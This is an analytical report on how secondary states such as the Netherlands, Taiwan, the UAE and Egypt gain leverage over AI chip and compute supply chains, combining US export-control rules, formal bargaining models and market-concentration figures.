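# The leverage of secondary states over AI chip and compute supply chains

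## Who supplies AI chips and which rules govern their sale

The most capable AI models run on chips that no single country can make. American firms design most of them, a Taiwanese firm manufactures them with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. Data centres around the world use these chips to provide *compute*, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. The United States and China compete for this hardware, and each restricts what the other can get. A *secondary state* is any other country that sells, hosts or buys a significant part of the supply. Secondary states include the Netherlands, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

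A secondary state has leverage when a larger power would lose something by refusing its terms. The amount depends on what the state makes or buys, and on which other suppliers or buyers it could turn to. American export law often determines those alternatives, because it covers many goods that have never been in the United States.

### From design software to data centre

The Californian company Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of all accelerators, the chips built for AI calculation, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's survey of concentration at each step of the supply chain. Nvidia owns no factory that could make these chips. Its engineers lay out the circuits in specialised design software, and three firms hold most of the market for that software. Synopsys and Cadence are American, while Siemens EDA has a German owner but grew out of an American company.

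The design then goes to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds the circuits in layers on a disc of very pure silicon. Japanese companies are the largest makers of these discs. For each layer, a lithography machine projects light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern, deposit new material and inspect the result. American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan make most of the other machines. ASML, a Dutch company, makes nearly all the lithography machines.

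ASML sells two generations of machine, and much of the diplomacy over chips concerns the difference between them. The older kind uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in its advanced versions. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners, put a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. The newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in one exposure. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never been free to ship them to China. A fab without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by splitting one layer into several DUV exposures, a technique called multi-patterning, but each extra exposure costs money and adds a chance of error. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that the 5-nanometre process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, costs 40 to 50 per cent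 more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. An ordinary commercial firm would not accept such high costs and low yields, but a firm that cannot buy EUV machines may have to, so sales of the older Dutch machines are still disputed.

TSMC makes Nvidia's processors. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processor fabrication at 92 per cent, though the figure comes from a 2021 study, before TSMC opened its plants in Arizona. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside them. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply all of it. TSMC also does about nine-tenths of the world's advanced packaging, the separate step that joins processor and memory into one working unit. Steps like these are *chokepoints*, meaning that so few suppliers control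 them that buyers cannot quickly find others. China has chokepoints of its own earlier in the supply chain, above all the refining of gallium, a metal that some chips require.

Assembly firms build the accelerators into servers, which go to data centres. American cloud companies own the largest share of the world's rentable capacity, but they do not have to put it in America. Cheap electricity, land and quick permits have drawn data centres to the Gulf and to Malaysia, which make no advanced processors. Buyers who cannot get Nvidia's products, or do not want the conditions attached, can turn to Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend series is the best-known rival. Huawei depends on SMIC to make its chips, so SMIC's difficulties with multi-patterning limit what Huawei can offer abroad.

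### Sellers and buyers

A *seller state* is a secondary state whose firms make something that others need for AI chips. A *buyer state* needs imported chips or computing capacity. The two have different *outside options*, meaning what a party can get elsewhere if it leaves the negotiation. The Netherlands, a seller state, can look for other customers. If ASML may not sell machines in Shanghai, it can perhaps sell them to fabs in Taiwan or Texas, though probably not at once and not in the same numbers. Egypt, a buyer state, would need another supplier, which in practice means Huawei instead of Nvidia.

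A seller gains little from being able to sell elsewhere if its other customers have already bought all they need, or if a foreign law forbids the sale. Turning to a rival supplier is a weak option for a buyer if the rival's chips are slow, scarce or hard to program, even if the rival is willing to sell.

Some countries are both suppliers and buyers. South Korea sells memory to Nvidia and buys Nvidia's accelerators, and Malaysia packages and tests chips for foreign companies while importing others for its data centres. The labels therefore describe a country's role in a particular negotiation. Governments and firms also have distinct roles. ASML wants to sell machines, for example, but the Dutch government decides whether it may. A chokepoint inside a country gives the government leverage only to the extent that the government can direct the firm that controls the chokepoint.

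### How American export licences work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to" the regulations. *Part 734*, which defines their scope, covers everything located in the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is. An etching machine made in California stays under American jurisdiction after a Taiwanese fab buys it, and moving it to a third country counts as a "reexport".

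Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on its technical classification, destination, user and intended use. If these together trigger a licence requirement and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS, which judges the application under a stated policy. For the most sensitive cases, that policy is a presumption of denial.

Two further rules allow American law to cover an accelerator that TSMC made in Taiwan or a scanner that ASML assembled in the Netherlands.

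Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls outside American jurisdiction if controlled American components make up 25 per cent or less of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few destinations under the heaviest American restrictions, such as Iran. For example, the maker of a $100 million European machine could ship it to China without American permission if it contained $20 million of controlled American parts, but might need permission if it contained $30 million. ASML's products long escaped American control because their American content stayed under 25 per cent (Bits&Chips, 2023).

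BIS has since removed the threshold for certain lithography equipment when the buyer will use it for advanced chips, so any American content brings the machine under American jurisdiction. The zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put the same equipment on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, according to a footnote in BIS's text. An exporting country can therefore exempt its machines from this rule by adopting its own control.

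The *foreign direct product rule* (FDPR) applies to foreign items based on how they were made, regardless of their share of American parts. An item is covered if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or an essential piece of equipment in that plant, is itself a product of such technology. BIS counts testing equipment as essential. Each version of the rule covers a list of products and a set of destinations or users, but its reach is wide because nearly every advanced fab contains American tools. The United States used the FDPR to stop TSMC and other manufacturers from supplying Huawei, as Bits&Chips noted. In January 2025 BIS extended the version for advanced computing chips to all destinations, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). An accelerator shipped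 from Taiwan to Riyadh is therefore subject to American rules even if it never enters the United States. The same version covers high-bandwidth memory, so it also affects South Korean producers.

BIS took the decisive step on chipmaking machines in December 2024, when it created new versions of the FDPR to limit advanced chip production in certain countries. The version for manufacturing equipment applies to a machine that merely contains a component made in a plant that uses American tools. Modern scanners contain many chips, and very few chips are made without American equipment, so a Dutch machine can fall under this rule even when its American content is tiny. Here too, a machine can be under US jurisdiction without needing a licence, because the regulations exclude some shipments from the requirement. Washington can offer this exclusion to governments that cooperate.

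American export rules are effective abroad largely because foreign firms depend on American suppliers. American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in Veldhoven or Hsinchu at will, but a company that ignored the rules would risk an order cutting it off from American goods. A chipmaker without American software, parts and servicing would soon be in difficulty.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the bargaining after it

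US export controls on advanced AI chips began in October 2022 and at first mainly targeted China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened them several times over the next two years. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set terms for chip exports worldwide.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full. Tier 1 held the United States and 18 partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Tier 3 held China and other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Tier 2 held everyone else, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Egypt, India, Switzerland and Mexico. This put the main seller states in the top tier and the buyers with the largest ambitions in the middle one.

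Firms based in Tier 1 countries could receive chips there under a licence exception after certifying that they would not pass them on. Tier 2 countries faced a quota, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) puts at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for 2025 through 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The quota equalled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator at the time, based on the chip's published specifications. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would review further applications under a policy of denial.

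There were ways around the ceiling. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for one recipient (some 1,700 H100s), did not need a licence, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS could also approve particular companies to build data centres. An approved company from the United States or a close ally could put chips in many countries, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of them in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Finally, a government could trade security commitments to Washington for an increase of up to 100 per cent in its quota, on terms fixed in advance. No government had done so by late February 2025, when the relevant list in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740—Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025) was still blank.

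The quotas never came into force. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries "downgraded" to second-tier status. The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) described the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and from other countries. The episode is weak evidence of what the middle tier's complaints achieved by themselves, because Nvidia and other American firms also wanted the rule gone, and the new president had his own reasons to drop his predecessor's policy.

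BIS promised a replacement in the same announcement but had not issued one by the end of the year. Governments that wanted large numbers of chips negotiated with Washington one at a time, most prominently the UAE and Saudi Arabia. They no longer faced a fixed ceiling, but they also had no published schedule of what they would get for a given commitment. In May 2025 BIS also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, which made the buyers' main alternative less attractive.

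BIS returned to general rules on 19 November 2026 with a regulation that removed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide FDPR for advanced chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The regulation restored earlier licence requirements for China, much of the Middle East and some other countries. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries covered, citing the risk of diversion to China, but excluded qualifying American-owned recipients.

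BIS's interim final rule on remote access also closed a gap that had benefited states with data centres. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company that could not import an accelerator could rent time on one in a third country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to fewer than 800 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Chinese tenants had given hosts such as Malaysia an alternative to American ones, but hosting the largest of them is now subject to this US licensing condition.

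### What states want from leverage

Buyer states want accelerators in quantity. Because the United States attaches conditions to the sale of American accelerators, they also want licences, preferably a lasting authorisation that doesn't require a new decision for each order. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have made AI central to their national development plans, as Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley observed in the Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (2024). They warned that an overprotective American policy could drive such countries to the markets of America's adversaries. Their warning shows that American analysts took this outside option seriously, but it does not establish that any Gulf government was ready to switch.

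Chip deals often include investment. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, announced a $1 billion deal in Kenya for a data centre, cloud services and AI research in local languages. A host country may care more about such projects, and the jobs and electricity supply it hopes will follow, than about the chips.

The value of security ties is harder to measure. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, and Japan, South Korea and several Gulf monarchies host American forces. Any of them might make concessions on chips to protect the wider relationship, or in exchange for something else within it. An observer who sees only the chip agreement can easily misjudge which side gained more.

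Seller states also want to run their own export policy. When the Dutch government puts a machine on its control list, Dutch officials decide on each application and can revise the list later, which they could not do if ASML had to apply to BIS. ASML may lose about as many sales either way. How useful this authority is depends on how far Dutch officials can depart from American wishes before the United States again claims jurisdiction over the machines.

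## Formal models: how an alternative supplier changes a bargain

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, a study of how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain power over its smaller neighbours. Both sides of a trade normally benefit, but Hirschman pointed out that one can benefit far more than the other, which gives it a reason to give way when its partner threatens to stop trading. He advised small countries not to do too large a share of their trade with any one great power, and devised an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was. According to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), economists later used the index to study competition between firms and left the politics of trade largely to other disciplines.

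These three economists have turned Hirschman's argument into formal models. The models describe precisely how an alternative supplier limits a great power's demands, but they leave out some of what makes real negotiations over chips difficult.

### The most a dominant power can demand

A great power often wants something from a foreign firm or government that it has no authority to command. It can instead offer a choice between complying and losing access to goods that it controls. Let V stand for what the target earns with access, V₀ for what it would earn without access, and T for the cost of complying. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, call the condition for compliance the *participation constraint*:

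V − T ≥ V₀

The target complies only if it would lose less by complying than by losing access. The most it will give up is V − V₀, which is the measure of power in the model. Suppose a planned data centre is worth 100 to a buyer state with American accelerators (V) and 40 with Chinese ones (V₀). Washington can then ask the state to give up as much as 60, in money or in policy concessions such as turning away Chinese tenants. If the Chinese chips improve until the data centre would be worth 70 with them, the most Washington can ask for falls to 30, even if the state never buys any Chinese chips.

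A dominant power can widen the gap by making access more valuable or by making the alternative worse. The second method explains some American demands that have little to do with the immediate deal. The United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, note that such equipment becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, so each refusal in Europe also made Huawei less attractive to countries that Washington could not pressure directly. A chip agreement that bars Huawei's accelerators could work the same way, leaving the buyer with a weaker alternative at the next negotiation.

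*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) argues that a refusal to buy does more harm the further the seller must cut its price to find other customers. In its account, Western sanctions on Russian oil had less effect than intended because China and India remained large buyers. The paper's demand curve allows a rough calculation. If a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 3 per cent, a seller that loses customers accounting for 30 per cent of demand can still sell its whole output by cutting its price 11 per cent. If it loses 90 per cent of demand, it must cut the price by more than half. These figures probably understate the cuts needed for lithography machines, because a chipmaker orders them for fabs it has already planned and would not quickly build another fab just because scanners had become cheaper.

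A seller state can also make the threat itself. In an example from Clayton and colleagues, withholding ASML's machines from China hurts China only to the extent that it cannot buy or build close substitutes.

The gap V − V₀ is the most the dominant power can collect, and in a real agreement it will usually collect less. It collects the whole gap in these models because it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the field, notes that if only one side can make offers, that side has all the bargaining power. In practice, however, officials from the UAE or the Netherlands can make counter-offers.

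The models also contain only one dominant power, or hegemon, while secondary states in the AI supply chain deal with two. Clayton and colleagues leave competition between hegemons to future research. In the models, the Chinese offer to a buyer of American chips is part of V₀. In reality, Beijing could improve its offer once it learned what Washington was asking, or make threats of its own. The theory therefore explains how an alternative protects a state from demands better than it explains how a state might play two suppliers against each other.

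### Why a small second supplier can matter

The loss from a cut-off depends on how well the remaining suppliers can replace the missing one. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, s. If one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, buyers change the ratio of the quantities they purchase by about s per cent. A high value means that buyers switch easily. Now suppose that the supplier that withdraws had a share w of the buyer's spending on an input. With a constant elasticity above 1, the cost of getting the same service from the remaining suppliers rises by a factor of

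(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1)).

Clayton and colleagues derive this expression for the price of a country's imports of one type of input. The table below applies it with an illustrative value of s = 3. The last column shows how much purchases from the remaining suppliers increase if the buyer's total spending on the input and those suppliers' prices stay the same.

| Share of spending lost | Cost of the input (1 before the cut-off) | Purchases from remaining suppliers |
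|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.29 | 1.7 times as many |
| 50% | 1.41 | 2 times as many |
| 85% | 2.58 | 6.7 times as many |
| 95% | 4.47 | 20 times as many |

An increase in the dominant supplier's share from 40 to 50 per cent raises the cost after a cut-off by about 10 per cent, while an increase from 85 to 95 per cent raises it by 73 per cent. Power is therefore nonlinear in market share, with the last few percentage points adding much more than the earlier ones. Clayton and colleagues also compare shares of 85 and 95 per cent, and argue that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market can protect a medium-sized economy from much of the pressure.

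Buying a little from a rival also creates little new dependence. If a state buys 90 per cent of its accelerators from American firms and 10 per cent from Huawei, again with s = 3, losing the American supply would roughly triple the cost of the input. Losing Huawei would raise it by about 5 per cent.

These figures are sensitive to the elasticity. Clayton and colleagues use a value of 6 for imported goods and 1.78 for financial services. Losing a supplier with an 85 per cent share multiplies the cost by about 1.5 at an elasticity of 6 and by about 11 at 1.78. They give no value for accelerators. A state whose programmers have written everything for Nvidia's software would find it harder to switch than one starting afresh, so there may be no single correct value.

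The formula also covers only imports. In the full model, domestic production reduces the loss, but most buyer states make no advanced accelerators and would get little relief from this. The full model weights each input by its share of the economy's spending, and accelerators are a small share in any country. The estimated loss may therefore be modest even when a government that has built its development plan around AI sees a very large one.

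The assumption that the alternative supplier can expand is a more serious problem for the chip trade. Clayton and colleagues hold prices constant and let the buyer rearrange all its purchases, which they consider suitable for the medium run. This is reasonable when a small country buys a common product, because the remaining suppliers can easily fill the extra orders. But a state that lost an 85 per cent supplier would have to buy almost seven times as much from the others, and Huawei can sell only what SMIC can make. If the remaining suppliers could not expand at all, the state would get only 15 of every 100 accelerators it used to buy, and its loss would be greater than the formula predicts. This error grows as the alternative supplier's share shrinks. A rival with a tenth of the market protects a buyer only if it has spare capacity or will divert chips from other customers.

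Export rules also make market shares harder to interpret. In the model, a low share implies that buyers find the product expensive or inferior. If buyers avoid Huawei because they fear American penalties, its low share will make its chips look like worse substitutes than they are.

Clayton and colleagues cite Russia as a historical example of the effect of a small alternative. After the annexation of Crimea in 2014, Russia expanded its own payment system and connected it to Chinese ones, and the financial sanctions imposed from 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. The case fits the theory but is hard to interpret because Russia was also earning money from oil sales to China and India, which may have blunted the sanctions more than the new payment channels did.

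### Two rules for dividing a deal

If neither side can dictate terms, they have to agree on how to divide the gains from a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two equally skilled bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from that side's *fallback*, the amount it would have without a deal. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to each side, however much it already has, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains.

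A buyer and a seller are bargaining over a deal worth 100, and the seller's fallback is zero. If the buyer's fallback is 10, it receives 10 plus half of the remaining 90, or 55. If its fallback rises to 40, it receives 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70. Under this rule, the buyer gains half of any improvement in its fallback.

A different approach models the negotiation as a series of offers. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide 100, and both lose from delay. If they are equally patient and can reply quickly, each gets about 50. If the buyer can also leave for another supplier and get 40 there, it still gets 50, because the seller knows that the buyer would do worse by leaving. If the other supplier's offer is worth 60, the buyer would leave rather than accept 50, so the seller raises its offer to 60 and keeps 40. Under this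 *outside-option principle*, an alternative has no effect unless it is better than what the buyer would have got anyway, in which case the buyer gets exactly the alternative's value.

The two rules are compatible because they apply to different kinds of fallback. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proved that alternating offers lead to Nash's division when the loss from delay, or the risk that talks will collapse, becomes very small. The fallback in Nash's formula should be what each side receives while the talks are deadlocked, or what it would have if an outside event ended them. In a strike, for example, it is the income that the workers and the company have until the strike ends. The second rule applies to outside options, meaning what a party could get by choosing to quit the talks.

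A buyer state that already runs a large data centre on Huawei's chips benefits from it throughout its talks with Washington. Its position resembles the Nash case, and a better Huawei chip directly improves its terms. A state that would have to abandon the American talks to sign an exclusive contract with Huawei has an outside option. If that contract is worth 40, mentioning it should not improve the state's terms. A seller state that keeps shipping older machines to China during negotiations is also in the Nash case, while one that has suspended shipments gives up income during the deadlock.

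Many cases fall between these. An election or a new export rule could end the talks and leave the buyer with an alternative worth 40. If the yearly chance of this equals the rate at which both sides discount future gains, say 10 per cent, the alternative counts at half its value under the formula in Binmore and colleagues' survey. The buyer then has an effective fallback of 20 and receives 60.

The split also depends on patience. If the parties are otherwise identical, one that discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets a third of the gain instead of half. A government in a hurry to open a data centre may therefore accept poor terms even if it has a decent alternative.

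The outside-option principle has some experimental support. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared it with the common practice of putting outside options straight into Nash's formula, and found that the principle predicted the outcomes better. However, an experiment cannot reproduce the pressures on a trade ministry, and the principle depends on the assumption that a party hears one more offer before it can leave. If a party can instead leave immediately after the other side refuses its offer, several outcomes become possible, including some in which a threat to leave for a modest alternative succeeds.

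Nash's rule also applies after trade has stopped. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a country that cuts off trade to force a concession. Each side's fallback is the political pressure it suffers from shortages while the crisis lasts, and the concession that ends the crisis equals half the difference between the pressure on the target and the pressure on the coercer. If the target suffers 30 and the coercer 10, the target concedes 10. If both suffer 30, it concedes nothing. A secondary state can therefore strengthen its position by being able to hurt the other side, even if it cannot reduce its own losses. In the model, the target's public can also tolerate some shortage before it blames the government, which lowers the pressure on the target.

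### Why dependence need not bring influence

The models above concern how two parties divide the value of an economic relationship. Hirschman made the broader claim that unequal dependence gives the stronger party political influence. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used bargaining theory to argue that it does not necessarily do so.

Suppose a chip deal is worth 100 and the American side, which needs it less, secures 70. It now also wants the buyer to remove Huawei from its telephone network. The buyer has already conceded 70 because of its weak position and has no reason to give up more for nothing, so the American side must return part of its gain, perhaps by accepting 58. Both sides benefit from that exchange if the removal is worth 15 to Washington and the buyer would lose 10 by it. The same would be true if the original split had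 been even or had favored the buyer. Wagner's criterion is whether trading economic benefits for a political concession leaves both sides better off than a purely economic agreement would, so the more dependent state might be the one that buys influence.

Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the participation constraint comes from different starting points. Wagner assumes that the bargainers have already divided the economic gains as far as their positions allow. In the later models, firms trade at market prices that leave the buyer with a surplus, and the dominant power threatens to take that surplus away unless it gets what it wants. The US government's leverage over AI chip buyers therefore depends on how much surplus they keep after paying for the chips, and it is weaker if Nvidia's prices absorb most of the benefit. Both approaches imply a conflict between profit and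 influence. Wagner argues that a large state that sets its tariffs to extract the most money from trade cannot also use that trade politically. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon may do better to sell cheaply, so that foreigners come to depend on its goods.

Wagner's model is limited to two parties with complete information about each other, so neither can bluff. Wagner expected unequal dependence to matter even less with more than two parties, but called the theory of such bargaining difficult and controversial. By 1978, Hirschman had also come to doubt how much influence trade confers, for reasons unrelated to the bargaining model.

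### When a threat to switch is credible

A threat is *credible* if the other side believes that the party making it would carry it out, given the consequences. Binmore and colleagues treat credibility as central to bargaining theory, because an opponent can dismiss an ultimatum that the party issuing it would regret enforcing. If the Netherlands stopped all EUV sales, it would do enormous damage to chipmaking in Taiwan and the United States. It would also deprive ASML of its most important product line and endanger the alliance the Netherlands relies on for its defence, so few people in Washington would take a Dutch threat to do this seriously.

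Dominant powers have the same problem. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, punishment does not hurt the punisher because the target is one firm, too small for its exclusion to affect anything else. Cutting off a country that has ordered hundreds of thousands of accelerators would cost American companies substantial revenue and might hand the customer to Huawei. A great power has one advantage, which Clayton and colleagues explain through the theory of repeated games. It negotiates with many countries, so it can gain from a punishment that hurts it but persuades the others to comply. A buyer state with only one large negotiation has less reason to accept such a loss for the sake of its reputation.

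Private information lets a buyer state bluff. It knows more than American officials do about how well Huawei's chips run its software and how much inconvenience its ministers would accept. It gains by exaggerating both, so the officials will discount what it says. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used this problem, together with the difficulty of making binding promises, to explain why rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. In a chip negotiation, private information can lead to a breakdown that neither side wanted. A state can make its claim more convincing by doing something that a bluffer would find too expensive, such as buying a sizeable Chinese system and running real work on it. Signing a memorandum of understanding with Huawei should not persuade anyone, because it costs almost nothing.

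Leaders can also try to commit themselves in public, so that retreating would be embarrassing. Binmore and colleagues describe a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which both sides do this, each announcing a demand without knowing exactly how large the penalty for backing down will be. They sometimes end in deadlock, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make deadlock less likely.

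Switching costs determine whether an alternative is good enough to use. Suppose a Huawei system would be worth 60 to a buyer, but moving to it would cost 25 for new software, training and equipment. Before the buyer spends that money, its outside option is worth only 35, and under the outside-option principle it gets 50 from the American side. Once the buyer has spent the 25 and cannot recover it, the cost is *sunk* and the option is worth 60, so the American offer rises to 60. The buyer has spent 25 to gain 10. Under Nash's rule, its share would rise from 67.5 to 80, a gain of 12.5, which is still less than the 25 it spent.

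More generally, under either rule, a state cannot recover the expense of preparing to switch in one negotiation if the preparation only removes the switching cost. Preparing may still be worthwhile if it can be used in several negotiations, or if the state also wants insurance against losing American supply. By contrast, a state that builds all its data centres around Nvidia's products makes its threat to leave less credible in the next negotiation. Clayton and colleagues call this a hold-up problem, in which a party makes an investment it cannot reverse and its partner then uses the lack of alternatives to demand better terms.

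### Who controls the chokepoint

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) developed the best-known theory of when a government can use a chokepoint on its territory. They argued that international networks tend to form around a few heavily connected hubs, and that states with authority over the hubs can use them against others. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a network position to gain a bargaining advantage.

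Farrell and Newman distinguish the *panopticon effect*, in which a state gathers information that passes through the hub, from the *chokepoint effect*, in which it cuts others off. To use either, a state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel the firms running it. In their case study of financial messaging, the United States and its allies together could demand data from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, and exclude countries from it. In their case study of the internet, American agencies could obtain information from American companies, but the United States lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other states off.

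Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had earlier expected networks to develop several competing hubs and inequalities between states to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman replied that large networks tend to produce lasting inequality. Their evidence comes from finance and the internet, and for supply chains they cite only anecdotal signs of the same process. Still, the chip industry resembles their account in an important way, since American law reaches many of its hubs through the tools and components inside foreign factories. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) also treats power as a product of the whole trade network. In its calculations, removing the trade imbalance between two countries hardly changes which of them is more powerful.

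SWIFT is a useful comparison for ASML. Belgium hosts SWIFT, a hub of world finance, but Clayton and colleagues observe that the United States typically presses SWIFT to join its sanctions. A dominant power can often deal with a firm directly, sometimes against the wishes of the firm's own government. The firm weighs what it would lose by complying against the American business it would lose by refusing, and has no reason to consider its country's bargaining position. A seller state may therefore find that the firm that gives it most of its leverage has already agreed to American terms. To prevent this, the state needs the legal power to forbid compliance, or enough to offer the firm in return for refusing, and both can be expensive.

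An alternative supplier also gives a buyer less leverage when the seller's government can retaliate in other fields. Clayton and colleagues treat the ability to combine threats across separate relationships as the main source of a hegemon's power. Suppose a buyer state would lose 10 by replacing American chips with Chinese ones and 25 by complying with an American demand, so it should refuse. If Washington can also restrict dollar payments and inflict a further loss of 40, the state would lose 50 by refusing and should comply. During the Suez crisis, for example, the United States threatened to withhold financial support while the pound was under attack, and Britain withdrew its troops from the canal. In early 2025 the Trump administration threatened Colombia with a 25 per cent tariff unless it accepted military flights carrying deported migrants.

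The claim that a rival with a tenth of the market can protect a buyer therefore holds only for a threat limited to that market. A state that fears wider retaliation would also need alternatives for defence, finance and exports. But a threat across many fields is less credible in a quarrel over a few licences, because carrying it out would do more harm to the state that made it and may seem out of proportion to the dispute.

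### Fragmentation and self-restraint

Diversification that is sensible for each country can leave all of them worse off. Clayton and colleagues show this with a model of financial services. Each country can use its own payment system or a global one run by the hegemon, and both kinds of system work better as more people use them. Governments first set taxes and subsidies, knowing that the hegemon will make its demands later. Since the hegemon will then take the whole gain from access to its system, a government loses nothing by keeping its banks out, and its domestic system improves because more banks use it. Every government therefore bars the global system, and all end up poorer than they would be if nobody could use that system for coercion.

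Complete separation is an extreme case in the paper. In its general model, governments move away from the hegemon's goods without necessarily abandoning them, but each move can still make the shared system less valuable and encourage others to move away too. This result depends on economies of scale, network effects or changes in world prices. Without any of these, a government's best policy in the model is to do nothing. Chips seem to meet the condition, because a modern fab is affordable only if it produces in great volume, and a programming system becomes more useful as more engineers learn it. If several states each supported a separate accelerator industry to protect themselves, they could all end up with expensive chips and little software.

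If power is nonlinear, so that the first few percentage points of alternative supply give most of the protection, a country can protect itself more cheaply by diversifying at the worst chokepoints and trading normally elsewhere. The capacity problem also limits this approach for AI hardware, because a second supplier is hardest to create at the chokepoints.

A hegemon can gain by demanding less. Clayton and colleagues consider a hegemon that promises to take only a fixed fraction of the value that foreign users get from its system. If the fraction is small enough, other countries use the system more, and both they and the hegemon are better off than under full separation. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as sets of rules that a dominant power accepts because they keep other countries in its network.

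Such a promise works only if foreign governments expect it to last. The AI Diffusion Rule's fixed terms for raising a quota limited what Washington could ask, though the rule was not purely an act of restraint. Washington dropped those terms within about four months. A buyer state that saw Washington abandon published terms so quickly has more reason to pay for an alternative supplier before the next bargain.

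## Measurements: how concentrated supply is and what rival suppliers can deliver

Whether another supplier protects a buyer from a cut-off depends on how much that supplier sells now and how much more it could sell. Economists measure how concentrated supply is now with an index from competition law, and two recent models trace the effects of a cut-off through the wider trade network. Only estimates exist of Huawei's spare capacity, most of them by outside analysts.

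### Concentration at each step

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is closely related to Hirschman's measure of trade concentration. It is the sum of all suppliers' squared market shares, with each share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu compiled the index for the main steps of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. In high-bandwidth memory, the largest of the three suppliers has about 57 per cent of the market. If the other two have 22 and 21 per cent, the squares of the three shares are 3,249, 484 and 441, which add up to the published figure of 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case 2.4.

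| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (Nvidia) | about 7,400 to 7,600 (implied) | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | about 8,500 (implied, by country) | 1.2 |
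| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

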